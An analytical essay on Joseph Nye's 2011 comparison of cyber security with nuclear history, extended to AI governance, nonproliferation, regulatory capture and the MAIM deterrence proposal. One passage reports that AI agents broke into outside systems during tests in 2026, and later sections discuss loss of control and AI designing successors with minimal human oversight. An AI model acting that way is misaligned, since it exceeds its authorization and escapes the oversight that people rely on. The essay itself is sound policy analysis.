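# Joseph Nye's "Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?" and the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons

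## What Nye argued in 2011

Joseph S. Nye Jr. (1937–2025) was an American political scientist who taught at Harvard for most of his career and held security posts under Presidents Carter and Clinton. He developed the idea of soft power, a country's ability to get what it wants by attraction rather than by force or payment. By late 2011, governments had begun to worry about attacks through computer networks but had no settled idea of what to do about them. *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (Nye, 2011) argued that they could learn from how an earlier generation had coped with nuclear weapons. Nye thought the two technologies "vastly different," but he wanted to compare how governments learn to handle a technology that is new to them. The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence.

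Nye had worked on nuclear policy in government. From 1977 to 1979, he was a deputy undersecretary of state and chaired the National Security Council's group on the nonproliferation of nuclear weapons, according to *Joseph S. Nye*, a profile from Harvard's Belfer Center, which he once directed. He later chaired the National Intelligence Council, which prepares intelligence estimates for the president, and served as an assistant secretary of defense. He died on May 6, 2025, at 88.

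In 2011, Nye wrote that learning happens between states when new knowledge gradually changes what they take their interests to be, and new policies follow. He had already applied this idea to Washington and Moscow in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987). He described a similar case from the Carter years in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987*. France had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and plutonium can be used in bombs. Nye recalled taking intelligence about Pakistan's weapons plans to a French official in Paris in 1977. The official replied that if this was true, France would have to change its position. Nye attributed the change to the French realizing that the sale ran against their own long-term interest, rather than to American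 pressure.

When the article appeared in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a journal that the US Air Force sponsors, in 2011, American cyber policy was barely formed. In 2009 a National Research Council committee had called the rules for American use of cyberattack "ill-formed, undeveloped, and highly uncertain," according to *Greater transparency needed in development of US policy on cyberattack* (2009). The Pentagon announced its first cyberspace strategy only in July 2011. In *Remarks on the Department of Defense Cyber Strategy*, which presented the strategy, Deputy Defense Secretary Lynn (2011) said that intruders had taken 24,000 files in a single break-in that March. He also admitted that the department did not know exactly how cyber would figure in its mission. Nye quoted Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who had sat in small meetings in Washington where nobody could settle on a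 course of action because nobody could foresee its long-term legal and policy consequences.

Nye wrote that the strategic study of cyber was chronologically where nuclear strategy had been in 1960, but conceptually closer to 1950. He did not explain how he chose 1960, but the intervals match. Mass use of the Internet began with the browsers of the mid-1990s, about fifteen years before he wrote, and 1960 was fifteen years after Hiroshima. A serious literature on nuclear strategy was appearing by 1960. Steven Miller, in *Cyber Threats, Nuclear Analogies?* (2017), points out that classics such as Bernard Brodie's *Strategy in the Missile Age* and Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* came fifteen or twenty years after the bombings. Strategists had far less to go on in 1950. The historian Ernest May called American nuclear strategy in the first five postwar years "chaotic," and Nye thought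 May would have said the same of cyber in 2011.

Nye's comparison of the cyber and nuclear timelines works better as a criticism of strategists than as a measurement, because the result depends on the starting date. Counting from 1969, when the military research network ARPANET, which grew into the Internet, began, cyber in 2011 was at the same point as nuclear weapons in 1987. Counting from the invention of the Web in 1989, as Nye does in his conclusion, it was at the same point as nuclear weapons in 1967.

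### Five differences and six similarities

Nye conceded that at first glance nuclear history seems to have nothing to teach about cyber, and he gave five reasons.

Nye argued that a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas an intruder can plant a logic bomb (hidden code that does its damage when triggered) in a power grid, where it may go unnoticed for a long time. Even after a cyberattack, investigators may not be able to establish who carried it out. Nye took both points from "Insights from Related Areas", a chapter of the National Research Council committee's 2009 report. Nuclear attacks are easier to attribute for three reasons that don't apply to cyberattacks. Satellites can trace most missiles to the country that launched them, laboratories can compare the residue of an explosion with the radiological signatures they have on file, and governments presumably keep their nuclear weapons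 under tight control, so a country's bomb implicates its leaders.

The gap in destructiveness is even wider. Nye borrowed a comparison from the analyst Martin Libicki, who thought that losing our computer networks could return us to the economy of the 1990s, while a major nuclear war could return us to the Stone Age. Not everyone in Washington agreed. Miller quotes the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which said in 2013 that a cyberattack could have "existential" consequences. But the board meant damage so wide that a government might lose control of the country, which would be terrible but much less severe than a return to the Stone Age.

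A cyberattacker can also do harm in small doses over time, whereas even the smallest nuclear strike crosses a dramatic threshold. Nuclear technology began in war, while the Web developed among civilians. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are fairly easy to tell apart, but 90 percent of American military telephone and Internet traffic travels over civilian networks, a figure Lynn had also given that July. Finally, nonstate actors can acquire cyber capabilities much more easily than nuclear ones. A terrorist group still faces steep obstacles to obtaining nuclear material, but anyone can cheaply rent a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

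Despite these differences, Nye identified six similarities. He called them strategic "rhymes," after the remark, often credited to Mark Twain, that history rhymes rather than repeats.

- Attack is easier than defense.
- Commanders can use the weapons tactically, in battle, or strategically, against the sources of an enemy's power.
- Planners have to consider both striking first and striking second.
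- Governments can automate their response when time is short.
- An attack is likely to have unintended effects that cascade from one system to another, because the technology is new and few people understand it.
- Smaller actors believe that the new weapon is an "equalizer," which lets them take on a large state directly.

This list also comes from the committee, which was more cautious about it than Nye was. In the National Academies Press chapter, the members wrote that the advantage of offense has "very different" consequences in the two cases. Nuclear powers that could not defend themselves relied on threatening to retaliate, but that threat is much less useful to a government that cannot tell who attacked it. The members also doubted that automated response was wise in either field, because a machine could be wrong about whether an attack was under way and who was behind it.

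### Comparing the learning

After both lists, Nye wrote that the experience of governments and private actors trying to understand a transformative technology and find a strategy for it was more important than any similarity between the weapons. The whole article depends on this step, but he spent only a few sentences on it. The reasoning seems to be that much of what went wrong in early nuclear policy came from competing bureaucracies, experts theorizing without evidence, and rivals misreading each other, and had little to do with physics. Similar institutions were now making cyber policy, so they could make the same mistakes.

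Nye warned that "historical analogies are always dangerous if taken too literally." Hurst Publishers' *Long Live Cyber War* similarly criticizes people who use analogies without saying where they fail, and gives the nuclear analogy as a good example. Nye did say where it fails, and did so before drawing lessons from it. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, Nye (2016) again pointed out its limits, writing that analogies drawn from nuclear deterrence mislead because nuclear deterrence aims at total prevention and no state expects to prevent every cyberattack.

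A harder problem is that learning depends on the technology. By Nye's account, Soviet and American leaders came to understand what nuclear war would mean largely through weapons tests and modeling, especially after the hydrogen bomb. Leaders do not learn in that way from small cyberattacks by unknown attackers. In Miller's history, nuclear weapons appeared suddenly, under one government's control, and the destruction of two cities showed what they could do, whereas the Internet spread over decades through private companies, and its dangers became plain only after much of economic life relied on it. Miller, who cites Nye's article, concludes that the nuclear framework does not transfer directly to cyber, though he is mostly testing strategic concepts such as deterrence and arms control. On the pace of learning, he reasons much as Nye does, and expects the argument over cyber deterrence to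 take years because the nuclear one did.

In a later interview with CyberWire, a cybersecurity news program, Nye said that states generally need about twenty years to adjust to a disruptive technology, but his evidence was a single case, nuclear weapons. Patrick Cirenza, in *The flawed analogy between nuclear and cyber deterrence* (2016), published by the Stanford research center CISAC, recommended considering other revolutionary military technologies as well. Nye had partly conceded this in 2011, when he wrote that biological and chemical weapons might in some respects make a better comparison. Computer viruses do resemble biological weapons in that they can spread unnoticed, copy themselves, and harm whoever released them.

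The inference from nuclear history to cyber security therefore holds for a modest purpose. It can alert officials to mistakes that institutions like theirs have made before, but it can't tell them how long similar developments will take in cyber security. Nye mostly respects that limit, though he comes close to exceeding it at the end, when he asks whether cyber, with the Web two decades old, might be nearing the point at which nuclear rivals began to cooperate.

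### The ten lessons

Nye drew four general lessons and six about international cooperation:

1. Technology keeps changing and upsets early strategies.
2. Strategy for a new technology lacks evidence.
3. New technologies strain relations between civilian leaders and the military.
4. Civilian uses complicate national security strategy.
5. Rivals can separately reach the same beliefs without yet cooperating.
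6. Learning comes in lumps, often after a crisis.
7. Governments learn faster on some issues than on others.
8. Military officers should take part in international contacts.
9. Deterrence is complex and involves more than retaliation.
10. Arms control should begin with problems that third parties pose, where rivals can both gain by cooperating.

The general lessons concern what happens inside a government, and Nye attached a nuclear episode to each.

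Nye uses the hydrogen bomb as his example of technology overtaking strategy. Strategists at first assumed that atomic bombs would stay too scarce to use on anything smaller than a city. *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), by Brodie and others, concluded that having more bombs would not guarantee an advantage, that deterring war was the only rational military policy, and that deterrence depended on a retaliatory force able to survive an attack. The hydrogen bomb arrived in the early 1950s and made destructive power practically unlimited. Nye thought it had a greater effect by allowing engineers to make warheads so small that several fitted in the nose of an intercontinental missile. Warning times fell below an hour. Strategists began to worry that small arsenals were vulnerable, both superpowers built far more weapons, and planners drew up elaborate schemes for fighting a nuclear war by striking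 the other side's forces.

Nye's own evidence makes this lesson less clear-cut than its heading suggests. He thought the strategists of 1946 had been right about the main point. Following the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, he noted that a few Soviet bombs deterred the United States in the Cuban missile crisis despite its overwhelming superiority in numbers. Technical change moved policy away from the early strategy but did not prove that strategy wrong.

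Nye treated the Web as the counterpart to the hydrogen bomb. Early cyber strategy concentrated on securing the network through better code, good computer hygiene, and "air gaps" that keep the most sensitive machines off the Internet. As society came to depend on the Web, attackers found other routes, through suppliers, employees, social networks, and devices that carry malicious code across an air gap. The parallel is loose, since the hydrogen bomb made attacks more powerful, whereas the Web gave attackers more targets, but Nye's advice doesn't depend on an exact match. He wanted strategies that officials could keep revising, that raised the attacker's effort relative to the defender's, and that let systems fail gradually instead of all at once.

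Nye illustrated the lack of evidence about nuclear war with a story about Alain Enthoven, one of the young civilian analysts whom Robert McNamara brought into the Pentagon in the early 1960s. In an argument over war plans, Enthoven retorted, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." The civilians had no nuclear war to study either, so they relied on calculations from economics. Nye cited the journalist Fred Kaplan's judgment that this method became a catechism over time. The government spent vast sums based on hypothetical scenarios. Learning is easier for cyber strategists because cyber attacks can do harm in small doses, a difference between the technologies that Nye had already listed, and hackers, criminals and spies supply fresh evidence every day. But nobody had yet seen a full cyber war between states. The attacks that blocked websites in Estonia and Georgia,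 and the Stuxnet worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, gave hints at most, and nobody knew how such a conflict would escalate.

The history of civilian control over nuclear weapons is alarming. After 1945 American politicians put atomic energy under a civilian agency and set up a joint committee of Congress to oversee it, but control of the deployed weapons still passed to the Strategic Air Command under General Curtis LeMay. In 1957 LeMay told Robert Sprague, who was helping to lead a civilian inquiry into the vulnerability of American nuclear forces, that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack he would destroy them on the ground. Sprague objected that this was not national policy. "I don't care. It's my policy," LeMay answered. Three years later, when President Eisenhower ordered a single war plan, LeMay's old command produced one for a 2,164-megaton strike on both the Soviet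 Union and China.

Nye allowed that Cyber Command, the Pentagon's new headquarters for network operations, had quite different leaders, but it had even less time. A nuclear attack would give about 30 minutes' warning, while Nye put the time between detecting hostile malware and disarming it at 300 milliseconds, which is 6,000 times shorter. He gave no source for that number, but his argument would hold even if it were ten seconds, which is still too short to consult the White House. Officials therefore have to delegate the decision beforehand, in rules of engagement, and decide in calm conditions where active defense becomes retaliation. LeMay meant to disregard policy, but with an automated response the danger lies more in how the rules are drafted, since no one will be there to overrule a bad instruction.

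The last general lesson concerns civilian uses, the subject closest to Nye's own career. In December 1953, Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a program under which the United States shared research reactors and other nuclear technology with many countries. Nye's article stresses the administration's fear that antinuclear feeling would discredit nuclear weapons and so weaken their power to deter. In 1987, he had called public relations secondary to the hope of winning promises of peaceful use, with some leverage to enforce them. The program helped create a strong lobby for nuclear energy at home and abroad, and that lobby helped India obtain the materials for its 1974 nuclear explosion. The United States had warned India that a test with American-supplied material would violate their agreement, but, as Nye told the American Archive of Public Broadcasting interviewer, the text was loose enough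 for India to disagree.

Meanwhile, the nuclear industry had come to steer the civilian agency and the congressional committee that oversaw it, a problem known as regulatory capture, and both cared more about promoting nuclear power than regulating it. When the Carter administration tried in 1977 to slow the spread of plutonium fuel, the industry and its allies in Congress fought back. A man from a large nuclear company told Nye he would do his best to get Nye fired. Nye was a party to the dispute, and the company would probably describe it differently. The industry gained this much influence even though nuclear power never became the cheap, abundant energy source its promoters had expected.

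By 2011 the Internet contributed far more to the economy than nuclear energy ever had, and private companies owned most of it. Nye thought a central cyber agency and a joint congressional committee might be useful, but he warned that they could develop the same problems as their atomic predecessors. He also worried about the companies' incentives. Price competition limits how much they spend on security, and they have good reason to hide break-ins that would frighten customers and shareholders. As a result, the government lacks reliable data and the country spends too little on protection. Nye cited a participant at a recent security conference who expected markets to price security properly only after something bad had happened.

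## How AI compares on Nye's points of difference

Security scholars were comparing AI with nuclear weapons years before ChatGPT appeared. In 2017, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* for Harvard's Belfer Center, with Nye among their advisers. They looked for lessons for AI in how the United States had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. According to Simonite (2017) in Wired, the study concluded that technologies such as autonomous robots could affect war and international relations as much as nuclear weapons had.

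Allen and Chan profiled AI by its destructive potential, cost, complexity, overlap between military and civilian uses, and difficulty of monitoring. They thought it came close to a "worst-case" profile. A government would want a dangerous technology to be expensive, complex and easy to monitor, and AI might be none of these. Their headings cover four of the five differences Nye listed in 2011, omitting only his point about small doses, though anyone assessing a dangerous technology might choose the same headings.

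They also graded past American policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists their goals as preserving the country's lead, supporting peaceful uses and limiting the risk of catastrophe. Those goals can conflict, as they did in Atoms for Peace, so the grades are hard to interpret.

Nye's 2011 article has had little visible influence on this literature. Hatz's review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history does not cite it. Writers on AI probably came to the nuclear comparison another way. The Chinese scholars Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting Past the Nuclear Analogy Trap"), point out that several prominent writers on AI and security, including Michael Horowitz and Edward Geist, had studied nuclear questions for years, so the comparison came naturally to them.

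Nye wrote about AI himself near the end of his life. *AI demands new thinking when it comes to national security*, his 2024 column in Arab News, describes a meeting of the Aspen Strategy Group, which he co-chaired and which brought together former officials, academics, businesspeople and journalists. Biological weapons were among the dangers that frightened him most. Countries banned them in 1972, when most people thought them useless because a disease could blow back on the side that released it. Nye feared that synthetic biology might produce a weapon that killed one group and spared another, and that a terrorist might not care who died.

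He also returned to a problem he had raised in 2011, that machines act faster than people can decide. Nobody has time to intervene when a missile is incoming, so humans have to specify in a weapon's code beforehand what it may do. Russian jamming was already forcing Ukrainians to program their devices to fire autonomously.

Nye discussed the nuclear comparison only briefly, mentioning the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections, and a 1978 agreement among leading suppliers to restrain sensitive exports. He wrote that the technologies obviously differ, but that this precedent "suggests some paths for AI." He did not say which paths, or mention his 2011 article.

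### The five differences side by side

Nye never applied his list of differences to AI. The last column here does so.

| Point of difference | Nuclear weapons | Cyber in 2011 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and attribution | Nobody can miss an explosion, and investigators can usually trace it | Hidden code can lie dormant, and attackers can stay anonymous | Outsiders struggle to see what a model can do, who is using it, and for what |
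| Worst case | Destruction of whole societies | Severe economic loss, but no existential threat in Nye's view | Disputed; some experts fear human extinction |
| Harm in small doses | No; even the smallest strike crosses a threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Origin and ownership | Began in war, under government control | Grew up among civilians, mostly in private hands | Mainly commercial, with private companies owning the leading models |
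| Barriers for nonstate actors | High, because fissile material is scarce | Low | Very high for training a frontier model, low for copying one |

AI is closest to cyber on detection. Nuclear programs leave physical traces. In 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet test, and within weeks the United States knew it had lost its nuclear monopoly. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, contrasts the fissile material, tests and delivery systems of a nuclear program with the code, user interfaces and model weights that AI developers produce. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file.

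Su and Jia argue that nuclear regulators know what the danger is but not where it is, whereas neither regulators nor developers of AI can predict which risks will appear. AI also makes attribution harder. Investigators who trace an intrusion to a company's AI agent still have to determine whether anybody ordered it, a question that arose in 2026 when agents broke into outside systems during tests.

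AI may be closer to nuclear weapons than to cyber in its worst case. Nye wrote in 2011 that cyber "does not pose an existential threat," but few experts would say that about AI as confidently. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with nuclear weapons because some failures of either would be catastrophic and irreversible, and gives runaway automation and AI-assisted biological weapons as examples.

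However, the evidence is much thinner than it was for nuclear war. Vermeer observes that planners could describe in detail how two states might destroy each other with hundreds or thousands of warheads, while the scenarios for AI lacked that rigor. Models have become far more capable since he wrote in 2024, so the scenarios deserve more weight now, but no event has made them as real to governments as Hiroshima made nuclear war. Unlike a bomb, an AI system would need a pathogen, a power grid, a weapon or some other means to do harm on that scale, so the size of the danger depends partly on how well people protect those things.

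Nye's column shows how hard it is to measure how much AI adds to a danger like biological attack. He quoted a RAND estimate that someone could resurrect a virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine could cost over $1 billion to develop. That ratio of 10,000 to 1 is a good reason to fear biological attack, but the estimate does not measure how much AI would lower the attacker's costs.

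AI is more like cyber weapons than nuclear weapons in that it can do harm on a small scale. People already use AI for disinformation, and biased systems can already affect important decisions, with no equivalent of the nuclear threshold. Policymakers can learn from frequent cases of fraud or bias, as they can from small cyberattacks. They learn much less from these cases about a loss of control or an engineered epidemic, which may not be a larger version of anything they have seen.

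The published comparisons seem to contradict each other on AI's barriers to entry. Vermeer lists an extremely high threshold of technology and expertise among the things AI shares with nuclear weapons, while *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* puts AI's barriers far lower. Distinguishing training from copying resolves most of the disagreement. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialized chips and scarce engineers, which few companies can afford. Copying the finished model costs almost nothing, and running it takes far fewer chips than training.

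Nuclear weapons can't be copied the way AI models can. A spy who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium for every bomb. Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies penetrated the program, and Ord concluded that AI laboratories with security as tight as Los Alamos would still leak key ideas and that rivals would stay close behind. Even with stolen secrets, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the Americans, while someone who stole a model's weights could start using the model almost at once.

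Some developers give away their models' weights. By late 2026, the best of these open-weight models came from China and were some months behind the best closed models. That lead is useful if defenders only need a better model than the attacker has. But if a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, the lead only delays the date when everyone can have one. So for nonstate actors who wait a few months, getting powerful AI is more like renting a botnet than obtaining fissile material.

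### Private laboratories and their regulators

Like cyber, AI is largely civilian, and governments control it even less than either of the technologies Nye compares. The Pentagon created the Internet, and public money also paid for early AI research, but commercial uses have driven AI's recent development. By contrast, Vermeer recounts that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material in the United States and the related technical information.

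Even so, the industry captured both the commission and its congressional counterpart, and by Nye's account the government disbanded them late in the Ford administration. An AI regulator would start much weaker, because the companies own the models, employ many of the experts and hold the records of what has gone wrong. Nye's warning about regulatory capture therefore applies more strongly to AI laboratories than it did to reactor builders.

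AI companies have also helped shape the debate over what a regulator should look like. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have argued for an international agency on the scale of the IAEA, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested the IAEA as a guide. They may be sincere, but a rule that protects the public can also be too expensive for smaller competitors to follow. Officials who depend on a company for technical advice will find it hard to tell whether the details of a rule it favors are meant to protect the public or to hold back competitors.

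Nye feared a cyber "iron triangle" of executive agency, congressional committee and industry. Vermeer is more favorable to cooperation with companies and considers it unavoidable for the most important technologies. A regulator needs the companies' knowledge, but relying on it gives them influence over the regulator. Some of the works that Hatz reviews suggest that private auditors check a laboratory's management and security under public supervision, while a public body evaluates the most safety-critical models itself. The government would then have at least some expertise independent of the companies.

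Nuclear law offers AI policy a model for assigning liability, which cyber policy lacked. Nye noted in 2011 that liability for faults in complex software was hard to establish, which limited what insurers could do to improve security. Nuclear liability rules often hold the plant's operator responsible, cap the amount owed, and require insurance or a government indemnity. Hatz cites work that treats these rules as a precedent for AI disasters. The cap needs care, though, because an industry that had captured its regulator would also ask for one.

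### The case against nonproliferation

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University argue against nonproliferation for AI, the policy people most often take from the nuclear comparison. They describe the nuclear nonproliferation regime as an export cartel whose members share nuclear material for energy but deny it to countries that want bombs. Such a cartel works only when outsiders cannot get the material elsewhere.

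They argue that AI has no such material. The nearest thing is compute, or computing power and the chips that supply it. A few companies dominate the supply: NVIDIA designs most of the advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved advanced NVIDIA chips into China on a large scale, Chinese companies have strong reasons to develop substitutes, and better algorithms can improve a model without more chips. Countries will also have less need for restricted chips if open models close behind the frontier are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes.

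Horowitz and Kahn also think the comparison misrepresents what AI is for. The most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. AI has uses throughout the economy, most of them unrelated to weapons. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already likened AI to electricity or the combustion engine. A country's first nuclear weapon transforms its position even if the weapon is crude, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might give its first developer a lasting advantage, though they call the idea unproven. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

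This is a convincing case against trying to keep AI from other countries permanently, but a less convincing one against trying to delay its spread, and the nuclear regime has largely been a policy of delay. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them. Nye (2024) wrote of nuclear proliferation that even if it "cannot be stopped, it can be slowed, and that can make all the difference." In his last column, *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?* (2025), he argued that a regime can constrain countries without perfect adherence.

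Nye wrote about nuclear weapons, whose spread governments slowed for decades, but export controls on AI chips may delay rivals by only months or a few years. Horowitz and Kahn accept that controls cause some delay and ask what a government intends to do with the time. Even if every rival eventually catches up, the delay could be very valuable if officials use it to test models or protect vulnerable systems.

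### Hatz's reply

Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics raise but argues that the comparison can be useful without close similarity, for three reasons. First, nuclear strategy provides concepts for describing rivalry between powerful states. Second, nuclear history provides warnings, such as the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which Moscow saw as an attempt to preserve the American monopoly. Third, because serious people once considered such a plan, others can now discuss equally ambitious ones for AI, such as an international monopoly over compute, without seeming naive.

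The reply works best for warnings, but a warning needs more similarity than Hatz suggests. The Baruch Plan is a lesson for AI only if today's governments would react to a stronger rival's proposal as Moscow did. They probably would, because Moscow's reaction had more to do with distrust and relative power than with uranium. The two cases therefore have to be alike in how governments behave, which is where Nye had looked for his lessons. Hatz also sees a benefit in discovering that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, but anyone who understands how easily software can be copied could see the problem with IAEA-style inspections without studying the IAEA.

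Drawing concepts and bold options from the nuclear analogy carries a risk that she does not weigh. Su and Jia argue that people pair AI with nuclear technology because each stood out from the other technologies of its time, but two exceptional technologies need not resemble each other. They worry that the pairing leads governments to treat AI as a security matter first, restrict open research, and neglect whichever technology comes next. Nuclear history has made international control of AI respectable to discuss, but it has also inspired calls for a Manhattan Project for AI. The analogy can put either idea on the agenda, but both need to be justified on other grounds.

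Hatz's method also limits her conclusion. She selected works that draw on nuclear history and make recommendations for AI, so her sample consists mostly of people who already found the comparison worthwhile. Her study shows how they use the analogy, but not whether their advice is good. She does not really disagree with Horowitz and Kahn about the IAEA, since she too thinks that copying it would be inappropriate. The difference is that Horowitz and Kahn believe effort spent on an "IAEA for AI" takes away from more practical work, while Hatz does not try to estimate how much.

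### A check against four technologies

Vermeer's study is a useful check on Nye's list because it compares AI with the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering as well as nuclear technology. He asks whether each technology poses serious risks, has both civilian and military uses, is hard for newcomers to develop, and depends on physical things that a government can control. The last condition is not among Nye's five differences. Nuclear technology meets all four conditions. Encryption poses serious risks and has both kinds of use, but it is easy for newcomers to develop and depends on few physical things that a government can control.

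By these tests, AI looks like nuclear technology while a company is training a frontier model, and like encryption once the weights are public. Vermeer concludes that AI partly resembles each of his examples but fully matches none, and that the right approach to governing it depends on how the technology develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive and tied to physical assets, he thinks parts of the nuclear governance system could be useful. If it poses little danger, governments could leave most of its governance to private standards bodies, as they did with the Internet.

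The harder case is AI that is both dangerous and easy to obtain. The American government tried to stop the spread of encryption software with export controls and failed, partly because constitutional protections for free speech made the controls legally doubtful. Vermeer therefore warns against any policy that relies heavily on controlling who has a model's weights. He suggests looking instead to genetic engineering, where scientists voluntarily halted some experiments in the 1970s and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on safety rules. But those scientists were a fairly small community that agreed on the risks. Vermeer notes that when campaigners published a letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, even many of the people who had signed it ignored it.

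## Deterrence, arms control and verification

Many analysts in 2011 thought that deterrence could not work in cyberspace, because a government cannot retaliate against an attacker it cannot identify. Nye drew on nuclear history to argue that this view was too simple. American strategists at first relied on threatening massive retaliation. The threat was believable if the Soviet Union attacked the United States, but not over a minor dispute, and Europeans doubted that Washington would risk New York to save West Berlin. The United States therefore added other measures, such as stationing conventional troops abroad and raising alert levels in a crisis. The American troops in Berlin could mount only a rudimentary defense, but Moscow could not have taken the city without killing some of them.

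### Deterring an unknown attacker

Nye thought that denial, entanglement and concern for reputation might deter an attacker even when nobody can prove who it is. Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed or to benefit the attacker. A bank that can restore its records within an hour is a poor target for anyone who wants to destroy them. Entanglement is mutual dependence, which means that an attack also harms the attacker. When the Chinese military urged the government to sell dollars to punish the United States for arming Taiwan, China's central bank pointed out that the sale would also hurt China, and the government sided with the bank. Reputation matters because an attacker can lose influence if most governments believe a rumor that it was responsible, even if the evidence would not convince a court.

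In his 2016 article on cyber deterrence, Nye treated the nuclear analogy as misleading and named four means of deterrence: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Denial and entanglement work without attribution. Norms require some attribution, because other governments can only shame a culprit they suspect. Punishment usually requires the most, but Nye noted that a victim can punish an unidentified attacker by publishing the attacker's code. Everyone can then patch the flaw it exploited, which can make an expensive weapon worthless.

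How much evidence a government needs to attribute a cyberattack depends on whom it has to convince. Its own leaders can rely on spies as well as network forensics, and the attacker never knows how much the government has found. The public is harder to persuade. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the US government blamed North Korea but held back its evidence, and many technical experts were skeptical until a leak suggested that American intelligence had access to North Korean networks. The leak made the accusation more believable but exposed a valuable source. Quick judgments can also be wrong. Many people blamed Russia for a theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, but the Justice Department later identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

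Nye's best evidence concerned the theft of trade secrets. For years China refused to distinguish commercial espionage from ordinary spying. The United States indicted five Chinese officers in 2014 and raised the possibility of sanctions in the summer of 2015. That September, Xi Jinping agreed with Barack Obama that neither government would support cyber theft of intellectual property for economic advantage. Nye wrote that China had changed its declared policy and might have changed its behavior.

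Nye's broad definition of deterrence includes trade, embarrassment and good defenses, so almost any attack that does not happen can count as a success for deterrence. He acknowledged that it is always difficult to show what caused restraint in a particular case, but he thought that whether to call entanglement and norms "deterrence" was mainly a question of words.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

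The best-known plan for deterrence in AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They reason that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage any attempt to gain that control. If every major power expects this, none should try. Saboteurs might begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers as a last resort.

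Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction but works differently. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has succeeded. In Nye's terms, this is closer to denial than to punishment, although the state denies its rival success by attacking rather than defending. This makes attribution less important, because the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project even if its owners would never learn who was responsible.

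The weakness of relying on denial is that a country may lose little by racing and failing. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a country loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well try. Suppose that success is worth V, the program costs C, and sabotage works with probability p. The expected gain from racing is (1 − p)V − C, so sabotage deters only if p is greater than 1 − C/V. If success is worth a hundred times what the program costs, sabotage has to work more than 99 percent of the time. If the rival also imposed a penalty of ten times the program's cost each time sabotage worked, 90 percent would be enough. These numbers are invented, but when the prize is very large compared with the program's cost, denial has to be nearly perfect unless the rival adds some punishment.

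Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would help even against a country determined to race, because that country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by doing so. They also doubt that any state would continue despite such a response. The first part of this reply is a good argument for slowing a rival down, but a rival that keeps going has not been deterred.

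MAIM also requires that each side can see what the other is building and can stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats both as conditions for stability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* adds that AI development must include a stage when rivals can notice the danger and still prevent superintelligence.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that nuclear deterrence had a clear red line, the use of a nuclear weapon, and that MAIM lacks one. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems design their successors with minimal human oversight, as the red line. David Abecassis thinks this process might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. They add that red lines can be vague. American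 generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

A vague threshold can deter, but MAIM also has the problem that outsiders may not know when a rival has crossed it. A power grid failure is obvious, but nobody outside a laboratory can easily tell how much of its research AI is doing. METR, an outside evaluator, examined that question with access to internal evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make a similar judgment, probably with less information, before deciding whether to attack.

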